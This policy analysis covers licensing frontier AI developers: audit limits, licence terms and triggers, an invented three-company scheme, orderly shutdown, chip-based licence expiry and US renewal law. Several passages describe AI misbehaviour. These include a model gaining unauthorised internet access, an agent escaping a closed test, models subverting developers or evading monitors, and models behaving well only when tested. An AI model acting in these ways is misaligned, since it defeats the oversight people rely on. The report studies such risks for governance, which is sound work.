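| Staff can stop a model within 35 seconds | Order a stop without warning and time it | Whether anyone would notice trouble soon enough to give the order |
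| Monitoring covers every internal use of tools | Choose uses at random and look for the monitoring records | Misconduct that the monitors cannot recognise |
| Nobody can alter the records of agents' actions | Try to change a test record | Whether the records contain everything that matters |
| Senior staff approve each training run | Compare the dates of approvals with the start of each run | Whether those staff understood the risk |

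A control can pass such checks and still fail later. On 20 September 2026 a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. An auditor who tested the network in August might well have missed the gap. OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. An auditor could still establish when the first alert arrived, who saw it, how long OpenAI took to carry out the halt and whether the repair worked.

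AI developers also resemble other companies most in their security and access controls. Auditors already know how to check who holds a password, whether a former employee can still log in, and whether staff have fixed a known software flaw. An experienced security firm could do much of this work even if it couldn't assess whether a model is aligned.

### Evaluators inside the company

The assurance an audit can give depends heavily on the auditor's access. For its June evaluation, METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, including a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. That was enough for METR to attempt to estimate the model's capabilities, but METR says checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

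METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect secrets, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

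In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements let the evaluators see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment.

Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by models against their developers' intentions:

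- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The publication terms are better than METR's were in June, though still restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee contradicted the company's official account, the report might therefore have to leave out what they said unless Apollo found other proof.

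thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of a promise Altman made in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. It also rests on an agreement with the company, so it gives the public no right to demand another assessment when the four months are over. A licensing law could make such access a condition of the licence and let the regulator, instead of the developer, decide what to leave out of a published report.

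### Competence and pay

Six people working full time for four months would put in nearly 4,000 hours, about ten times as many as WorkSafe Victoria spent on a licence renewal. Apollo's assessment covers only one danger at one company, so a full audit of every frontier developer would need many more skilled people than these four groups supply. The people best able to judge a frontier model's training often work for the developers, and they may have worked for the company they would audit or hope to work there.

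Auditors also lack an agreed standard to check against. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that AI progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee models. The institute wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. OpenAI asked Congress in September for national testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. These companies know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain from an easy standard.

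Payment creates a further conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own licensed verifiers. There are few such developers, so losing one client could ruin a verifier, and developers might stop hiring a strict one. The regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of their checks. That would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a developer's goodwill if the developer decides who gets access.

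### A standard that the company can change

If there is no official standard, an auditor can still check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the company's published policy for testing its models and handling dangerous ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The policies also state that the company may update them.

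An update can change a developer's framework substantially. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then dropped the pledge and rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

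Suppose Anthropic had trained a model without adequate safeguards and without such a lead. An auditor checking whether the company had paused would have found a broken promise in January and full compliance in March, although the danger was the same. A regulator that measured only whether companies kept their commitments would also favour those that promised little, since a vague commitment is hard to break.

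Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their frameworks. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek reports that the company had admitted the framework was out of date, so holding OpenAI to the old text would have helped nobody. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, also says the company will update it as its processes and the legal requirements change.

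A regulator could deal with this by judging a developer against the framework in force when it granted the licence, and by requiring approval for any change that weakened it. It would also need to assess whether the framework was adequate. Buhl and colleagues say a developer's safety case must show that it followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

### Judging management instead of catastrophe

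Supporters of licensing can reply that no regulator measures catastrophic risk directly. WorkSafe's inspectors checked whether a sample of a refinery's safety controls worked, without calculating the chance that the refinery would explode. If that is enough to license a refinery, supporters may ask why an AI developer should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

The reply is strong for familiar dangers. Thieves who want a model's weights exploit the same weaknesses as other thieves, such as stolen passwords and careless employees. A company that ignores alerts or cannot stop its agents is plainly taking risks, even if nobody can quantify them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could write specific rules for the risks they understand better and use safety cases for the rest. Under such rules, an inspector could penalise poor security without first determining how dangerous the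 model is.

The comparison carries over less well to the behaviour of the models. Engineers know how a stuck pressure valve can lead to an explosion, because they understand the physics and have investigated many accidents. They know much less about which safeguards would stop a highly capable model that was trying to get around them. Inspectors can also rely on a valve to work the same way whether or not anyone is watching, which they can't assume of a model. Even the older industries have made serious mistakes about what to measure, as Texas City and Davis-Besse showed.

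A licensing office could therefore defend shortening a developer's licence if the company had left its network open or ignored an alarm. Passing results on tests of the developer's models would be a much weaker basis for lengthening a licence.

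## How could the length of an AI licence be set and changed?

Inspectors can judge how a developer runs its safety work better than they can judge its models. This favours licensing the company and basing the length of its licence on its conduct. But models improve so fast that a licence could be out of date long before it expired, so a sensible scheme would combine short terms with reviews triggered by important changes.

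### Who should hold the licence?

A government could license a company, a single training run or the deployment of a single model. Licensing each training run lets officials intervene before a dangerous model exists, but gives them little evidence to judge it by. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating companies, point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine while it is still in training. Licensing deployment lets officials test a finished model, but is too late to prevent dangers that arise inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack.

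The risk from the next model depends on what it can do and how well its developer controls it. The developer's past performance is a poor guide to the model's abilities, some of which may be new, but a much better guide to control if the same staff, networks and procedures will handle the model. A company that needed weeks to notice a break-in will probably be slow again unless it has changed its monitoring.

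Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banks. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can rarely do anything that makes it riskier, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, which is a reason to supervise the whole bank. AI developers are more like banks. If a flawed model helps to build its successor or guard the company's network, the damage can spread well beyond that model's users. This also makes long licences risky, because a developer could hand its monitoring to a new and unproven model halfway through a term.

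A government could give a company a licence whose length depends on its safety record, and also require approval for each unusually large training run and each release of a much more capable model. A careful company with a dangerous model could then keep its long licence but would have to meet stricter conditions for that model.

The law would have to define the company broadly. Otherwise, a developer on a short licence could move its research to a new subsidiary and start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that rules may need to cover closely related groups of firms. Their sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Including planned spending would cover a well-funded newcomer before its first big training run.

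### How quickly a licence goes out of date

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. Anthropic gave a similar figure in June. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months. The table also shows growth at half that rate.

| Length of licence | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
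|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 181 times |
| 10 years | About 1.1 billion times | 32,768 times |

If the best model today can complete a ten-hour task, and that length doubles every four months, the best model in five years would complete a task of about 328,000 hours, or more than 160 years of one person's work. It is hard to say what such a task would be. This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast, since progress could slow or speed up. Nor does a model's danger rise in direct proportion to how long it can work.

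Even so, the shorter periods matter for a regulator. In Victoria, WorkSafe starts preparing for a renewal about 18 months before a licence expires. Task length would grow almost 23-fold in that time at the faster rate, which means much of the evidence gathered at the start would concern models the developer had since replaced. An AI regulator would have to work much faster than WorkSafe, or focus on evidence about the company that stays relevant for longer.

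No single licence length suits both the pace of AI development and the time inspectors need to gather evidence. A six-month licence would keep up better with changes in the technology, but inspectors would have little time to see whether repairs had lasted.

### Terms that end on an event

A regulator could end a licence when the developer's activity changes enough to make the old assessment unreliable, rather than on a set date. A large rise in training computation is probably the easiest such change to write into law. For example, a licence could end when a developer plans a training run ten times larger than any the regulator has reviewed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At exactly fourfold a year, a tenfold rise would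 take about 20 months.

However, developers could avoid this trigger fairly easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computation that produces artificial training data, or training runs that fail and restart. They also cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the usual regulatory thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways around a computing threshold. A developer can improve an existing model with a little extra training, transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, or let a model compute for longer each time it answers.

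A threshold based on capability, such as a model's ability to break into networks without help, is closer to what worries regulators. But capability tests are unreliable, and a developer that does not test its model will not discover that it has crossed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this kind of trigger would give developers a perverse incentive to avoid investigating dangerous properties. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring tests on fixed dates and running some of them itself.

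A serious incident is a good reason to review a company, just as British chemical plants must carry out a review after a major accident. Ending the licence automatically would discourage companies from reporting incidents, whereas a review lets the regulator distinguish a company that found and fixed a problem from one that hid it.

The regulator should also review the licence when someone new takes control of the company. The people who earned a long licence may leave, and without this review a developer with a poor record could buy a smaller developer to get its licence. A sale is easy to confirm from company records, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

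Nobody can dispute whether a calendar term has ended. Calendar terms also catch gradual decline, such as a security team losing a few people each year without any single event to prompt a review. Car makers similarly recommend a service after a year or 10,000 miles, whichever comes first. An AI licence could have a fixed end date and an earlier review if one of the listed events occurred.

It would be better for the event to start a review than to end the licence at once, since a test result could otherwise leave a developer unlicensed overnight. During the review, the regulator could use a hold point, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. The developer would keep its existing services running but could not train a larger model or release a more capable one until the regulator agreed.

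### A worked scheme

The following scheme and the companies in it are invented. It licenses companies under five rules:

- **First licence.** Every developer starts with 12 months, including those already in business.
- **Minimum requirements.** The developer must protect its model weights to a set standard and monitor every internal use of tools by its models. Staff must notice and stop a forbidden action by an agent within 24 hours in at least three of four unannounced drills a year. The company must report serious incidents within three days of finding them. No good score on anything else can offset a failure.
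- **Extension.** A renewed licence lasts 12 months, plus three months for each of four practices that inspectors have verified, up to a maximum of 24 months. The practices are giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, searching old records for missed incidents, finishing safety repairs on time, and keeping a tested plan for shutting down.
- **Early review.** The regulator has 60 days to review a developer after a serious incident, a new capability threshold, a change of control or a plan for a tenfold larger training run. The hold point applies until it finishes.
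- **Step down.** If a developer fails a minimum requirement, its licence ends six months after the finding. If it has put things right by then, it gets another 12 months with no extension. After a second failure within two years, the licence ends six months later with no renewal.

The regulator can still suspend a developer immediately if the danger is urgent. A developer gets no extra time on its licence for good results on tests of a model's behaviour, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

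*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators first require developers to follow broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", under close supervision, and add more specific rules as they learn more. Specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. But a company about to lose its licence needs to know exactly what it did wrong, so specific rules suit the minimum requirements better. Broad principles would fit the extensions, where a company would lose three months over a disputed judgement rather than its business.

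The drill requirement allows one failure because even careful developers sometimes fail one. Suppose a careful developer has a 98 per cent chance of passing each drill, a careless one has a 50 per cent chance, and the drills are independent. If the rule allowed no failures in a year's four drills, the regulator would catch 94 per cent of careless developers but wrongly penalise about 8 per cent of careful ones. Allowing one failure cuts wrongful penalties to about 0.2 per cent of careful developers, but the regulator would then catch only 69 per cent of careless ones.

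Larkfield is a careful developer whose first licence starts on 1 January 2028. In March one of its agents reaches the internet from a closed test, and staff stop it within two hours and report it the next day. The incident does not count against Larkfield. In August the company plans a training run 12 times larger than its previous largest, which triggers an early review. The regulator asks it to separate its training network from its other systems, then approves the run after 45 days. By December inspectors have verified three of the four practices, though some repairs were late. Larkfield's next licence lasts 21 months.

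Denholm, a careless developer, also starts in January 2028. It prepares well for its first year, passes its drills and earns an 18-month licence, only three months shorter than Larkfield's. Then it cuts its monitoring team. It fails drills in February and April 2029, and on 1 May the regulator finds that it has broken a minimum requirement. The regulator shortens its licence to end on 31 October 2029, eight months early. Denholm's models have the best test results of any developer, but these cannot prevent the cut. Without the step down, the regulator could not have shortened its term until July 2030.

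Denholm rebuilds the team, passes four new drills and gets a 12-month licence from November. On 1 January 2030 inspectors discover that Denholm's managers have been hiding a break-in for seven weeks. This is the company's second failure within two years, so its licence will end on 30 June and will not be renewed.

Tarn is a new entrant that plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research. Its first licence starts on 1 July 2028. Tarn has no earlier training run from which to measure a tenfold increase in computing, so it agrees a computing limit with the regulator in its application. In March 2029 an investor buys a controlling share and wants to reduce the security team. After the early review, the regulator allows the sale but makes the size of the team a condition of the licence. Inspectors later verify two practices, so Tarn's second licence lasts 18 months.

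| Developer | First licence | Second licence as granted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 12 months | 21 months, to September 2030 | No change |
| Denholm | 12 months | 18 months, to June 2030 | Cut to October 2029, renewed for 12 months, then cut to June 2030 with no further renewal |
| Tarn | 12 months | 18 months, to December 2030 | No change |

No scheme of this sort could have identified Denholm as careless in its first year, because Denholm behaved well at the time. This scheme relied instead on drills during the second licence. It also deliberately keeps the reward for good practice modest, because a long licence is worth most to a company that intends to stop taking care, as the Eastmere model showed. Even within the 24-month maximum, task length would grow 64 times at the current pace.

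The choice of four practices is harder to defend, because developers would concentrate on those four and might neglect others that matter just as much. A regulator could change the list every few years, but developers that had planned around the old list could reasonably complain.

### Shutting down in an orderly way

Suspending AI models without preparation can cut off users the order was not aimed at, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The company received the government's order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying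 Fable 5* (2026). This also took Mythos 5 away from the small group of partners who were using it to find and fix security flaws.

Denholm has six months' notice, so it can do better. On 1 January 2030 it stops its training runs. This is technically routine. Runs often fail and developers restart them from a saved copy, so Denholm loses only the work since the last save. It also has to stop the agents its staff use for research, which could otherwise keep improving its models without an official training run.

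Denholm then warns its customers that its services will end in June. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the June shutdown, and a regulator could similarly let Denholm move customers to an older model. Some customers might need longer, such as a hospital that had built the model into its records system. Whether to allow this depends on why the licence is ending. If the problem is in Denholm's research, its existing services can probably continue for a while under supervision. If a deployed model is dangerous, the regulator should withdraw it quickly despite the disruption.

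The weights remain dangerous after the services stop, much as a closed reactor still contains radioactive fuel. Denholm has to find all copies, including those on test machines and with cloud providers, and move them to secure storage. Its duty to protect them should continue until it destroys them or transfers them to a licensed developer. But a company with no income may struggle to pay its security staff, and its creditors may want to sell the weights, which could be its most valuable asset. The law could require developers to set money aside for security while they are trading, and allow only licence holders to buy weights.

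A developer that loses permission to supply a model may also be able to regain it. On 26 June, Anthropic regained permission to supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 1 July it reopened Fable 5 to the public. It had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique behind the government's concern in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before.

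None of this works if the developer has already published its weights. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can stop answering customers' requests. Anyone can copy published weights. People can then run their copies on their own computers without contacting the developer, remove the safeguards with further training and pass the result to others. A regulator can order websites to take the weights down, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

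The end of a deployment licence would have almost no effect on the use of a model with published weights. The regulator therefore has to make its only effective decision before release, and consider how people might use the model for many years afterwards. Ending a licence would also have almost no effect on the use of stolen weights, which is why weight security belongs among the minimum requirements.

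### Chips with expiring licences

Some researchers have proposed building expiry into the chips that train and run AI models. O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works normally only while it has a valid digital licence. Each licence covers a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. The system needs a meter to track use and a mechanism to restrict the chip.

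Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design with thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
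4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation it permits.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it controls.

Because each licence matches one random number, the owner cannot use it twice. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection. To get around the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

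A chip that carries out 400 trillion operations a second in practice would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days of constant use. In that time, 100,000 such chips would together perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If the chips were idle half the time, each licence would last twice as long. A regulator could give careful developers larger allowances than careless ones, who would then have to apply more often.

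*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this kind of licence as a pause button that governments could use even after companies had installed the chips, so a developer could not simply ignore an expiry date. But the meter only counts operations, so the regulator would still have to judge whether a training run is safe. A simple meter would also restrict a hospital's records system in the same way as a dangerous experiment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, so that some work could continue without a licence.

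The technical problems are serious. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with years of physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues ask how to stop owners tampering with the meter, what it should count, and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would permanently stop working. Petrie proposes keeping backups and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key. He would also make each licence last for days, so that a broken connection would not immediately shut down a data centre.

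More efficient training methods would weaken the system too, because developers could build a more capable model with the same allowance. Ansari says on-chip meters and built-in off-switches both still need research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms began in 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and 2035. Existing chips count some operations, but their owners could interfere with those counters through the chip's own software.

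Congress has so far concentrated on finding chips. In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, was close to passing as part of a defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also plans to require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that checks where their chips are. Neither measure would switch off a chip, but Representative Bill Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

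In the meantime, a government could require cloud companies to cut off any developer whose licence had expired. Ansari thinks this is possible now because cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules. The requirement would not stop a developer that owned its data centres, and other developers could look for a cloud provider in a country with looser rules.

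## Could a regulator refuse renewal, and could the power be abused?

A US regulator could lawfully refuse to renew a frontier developer's licence, but the developer might keep operating for years while officials and courts considered the case. Meanwhile, politicians, customers and investors would press the regulator to give way. An official acting in bad faith could use each renewal to demand favours unrelated to safety. Several of the rules that would prevent such abuse would also slow down a justified refusal.

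### A one-year licence that lasts 31 months

Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a federal licence for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency makes a final decision on renewal, as long as the holder applied properly and on time. States can have similar rules for their own licences, as Maine does under the Maine Revised Statutes' *Expiration*.

Suppose a developer holds a one-year licence for 2028. It applies for renewal on 1 November, which would meet the 30-day deadline that many nuclear licence holders face under eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*. The regulator finds serious weaknesses, holds a hearing and refuses renewal on 1 August 2030. The one-year licence stayed in force until that decision, so it lasted 31 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 215-fold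 in that time, compared with eightfold in one year.

Section 558(c) therefore removes much of the pressure that an end date creates. The company still has to apply, but if the agency does nothing, the licence stays in force, much as an indefinite licence would. A company that expects a refusal gains from every delay. The rule still has a sensible purpose. Without it, a careful company could lose its business because an agency was short of staff.

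The rule in section 558(c) would probably not extend a licence for a single training run. In *Miami MDS Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, a federal appeals court decided that section 558(c) did not extend construction permits because they did not cover a continuing activity. A training run, like construction, has a natural end. Running an AI company looks much more like a continuing activity. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, treats all its licences as continuing unless the licence itself clearly shows otherwise, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

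Setting a short maximum term in the law might not avoid the problem. The Supreme Court case *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad* was about whether the rule applied to temporary shipping permits that Congress had limited to 180 days. Congress could prevent a similar dispute over AI by stating expressly that section 558(c) does not apply, or by limiting the extension to, say, 90 days. A hold point could stop the developer from training a larger model in the meantime.

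A pending application does not fully protect a dangerous company. An aviation rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of part*, confirms that the government can still end an extended permission by lawful means. But section 558(c) also requires an agency to give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence early, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

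The worked scheme's invented regulator would probably have to follow this rule when it cut Denholm's licence short. After its failed drills, Denholm would be entitled to a chance to improve, which the scheme gave it. The exception for wilful violations would probably apply when Denholm's managers hid a break-in. The wording about notice and a second chance does not mention refusals to renew, so an end date still gives the regulator some advantage.

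### Does a licence holder have a right to renewal?

The Constitution may also require a hearing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is legally entitled to. This normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

A licence that ends on a fixed date can limit this duty. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his entitlement ended with the contract. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would avoid creating an indefinite entitlement by letting licences lapse.

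An AI licence might be harder to end. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day as *Roth*, the court gave a college teacher who had worked under a series of one-year contracts the chance to prove that the college's practices amounted to a promise of tenure. A regulator that renewed every competent developer's licence year after year could create a similar expectation. A law that guaranteed renewal to any company meeting published standards would give the company an even stronger claim.

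When a company has an entitlement, courts weigh its interest against the government's and consider how many mistakes extra procedure would prevent. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. In emergencies the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as when it seizes diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for an AI model that poses an imminent danger. A licence refusal based on months of poor maintenance would be harder to defend as an emergency.

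A company could then ask a court to overturn the refusal as arbitrary, for instance because the regulator ignored important evidence. It could also argue that the regulator had no authority. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think licensing needs a new law.

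Even with a new law, the standards could fall behind the technology. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before publication and another 90 afterwards, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. The whole process could take eight months, and at the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fourfold in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. That would help a regulator keep up, but it would also let a dishonest one change the standards just before a particular company's renewal.

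### Could a developer claim free speech?

A developer might also argue that licensing restricts its freedom of speech. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but probably not model weights, which people cannot read.

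If the licensed activity were protected speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts. The government would also have to justify each refusal. That would conflict with conditional tenure, which is meant to make the licence holder prove that it is fit.

The regulator could reduce this risk by judging how the company operates instead of what its models output. Courts are more tolerant of rules that don't depend on the content of speech, and requirements to protect model weights from theft or to stop a disobedient agent within 24 hours have little to do with content. Requiring a model to refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to controlling content, so the government would probably have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest.

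Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive a court challenge. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. But rules about security and supervision would be easier to defend in court, and inspectors can check compliance with them more reliably.

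### Would anyone believe the threat?

A legal power to refuse renewal has little effect if companies expect the regulator never to use it. In the Eastmere model, a company on five-year terms would spend up to 32 per cent of its profit on care to protect its licence. If politicians allowed only one in ten of the refusals that inspectors recommended, a careless company's chance of renewal would rise from 60 to 96 per cent, and the most a company would spend on care would fall to about 5 per cent of its profit.

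A regulator would find it hard to refuse renewal to a frontier developer because so many others depend on it. Businesses build products on its models, investors have paid for data centres that need customers, and the government is itself a customer. The Center for American Progress says that only three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, and that OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. An official who refused to renew OpenAI's licence might have to justify cutting off software that the military uses.

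Foreign competition is another argument for renewal. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can regulate domestic use of AI, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. If an American developer closed, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would carry on. This argument is stronger against stopping the whole industry than against refusing one company, because the other American developers would also carry on and could hire the closed company's staff and take over its customers.

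The June 2026 shutdown shows that the US government will sometimes withdraw a leading product despite the disruption. But it was brief and covered only two models. Permanently refusing a licence to the whole company would be a much larger step.

### What happened when regulators refused

London has tried something close to performance-based licence lengths with a large technology company, Uber. Transport for London licenses the city's private-hire operators, normally for up to five years. It gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012, then became increasingly worried about passenger safety.

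| Date | Decision on Uber's licence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 4 months | Transport for London |
| September 2017 | Refused | Transport for London |
| June 2018 | 15 months | Magistrates' court |
| September 2019 | 2 months | Transport for London |
| November 2019 | Refused | Transport for London |
| September 2020 | 18 months | Magistrates' court |
| March 2022 | 30 months | Transport for London |

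In 2017 the regulator refused to renew Uber's licence, citing how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. By the 2018 hearing, Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified and said it had reformed. In 2019 the regulator found that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Each time, the court considered whether Uber was fit on the date of the hearing, by which time it had had months to improve.

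Uber kept operating throughout, but the regulator's threat to close it seems to have produced real changes. If Uber had closed, Londoners could have used other taxis, but a business that relied on one developer's AI might have no substitute ready.

American authorities have both stood firm and backed down over broadcasting licences. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, faced complaints in the 1960s that it discriminated against Black viewers. The FCC renewed its licence for one year in 1965 instead of the usual three, then for a full three years in 1968. A federal appeals court took the licence away in 1969. A non-profit group ran the station until the FCC chose a permanent owner, so viewers kept the service.

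In 1980 the FCC refused to renew the licences of three television stations owned by RKO General, a large broadcaster. The appeals court upheld only the Boston refusal, mainly because RKO had not been honest with the regulator. RKO gave up that station in 1982, more than a decade after the dispute began. That same year, Congress passed a law that let RKO keep its New York station by moving it to New Jersey. A determined regulator can therefore remove a major operator, but the case may take years and legislators may rescue the company.

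Under current broadcasting law, the FCC can refuse to renew a station's licence, or renew it for less than the normal maximum of eight years, if the station has not served the public interest or has seriously broken the rules. Congress would therefore have an American precedent for shortening the licences of careless AI developers.

### Renewal as political leverage

The danger that officials will misuse renewals is just as well documented. On 15 September 1972, during the Watergate investigation, President Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television licences were due for renewal. Within months, groups that included some of his supporters challenged the licences of the newspaper's two stations in Florida.

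The FCC eventually renewed both licences, but Katharine Graham, the newspaper's publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that the company's share price had fallen by more than half and that its legal costs had exceeded $1 million. Nobody proved that the White House had organised the challenges. But uncertainty about renewal can harm a company under pressure even if the regulator behaves properly in the end.

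Shorter terms give officials more opportunities to abuse the renewal power. A president who serves four years would be in office for four renewals of a one-year licence, but for at most one renewal of a five-year licence. Officials could put pressure on a company without refusing renewal, by delaying a decision or asking for another report until the company did what they wanted.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies expect to earn more from their new products than from their old ones, so even a profitable company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator that must approve its next drug. An AI developer would have a similar reason to please the office that renewed its licence. This would encourage care if the office cared about safety, but the company would have just as much reason to offer political loyalty if the office wanted that instead.

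The government had a plausible security reason to act in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. Mythos had unusual hacking abilities, and someone who evaded its safeguards could have attacked many systems before a court heard the case. Publishing the details might have helped attackers. The Commerce Department lifted its controls once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which is consistent with a security motive. The Center for American Progress, one of the government's strongest critics, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

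But the think tank also suggests that officials may have another motive. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the department's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute over a contract for classified work. The think tank worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or favour a developer in which the president's family had invested. It does not claim that any of these things has happened.

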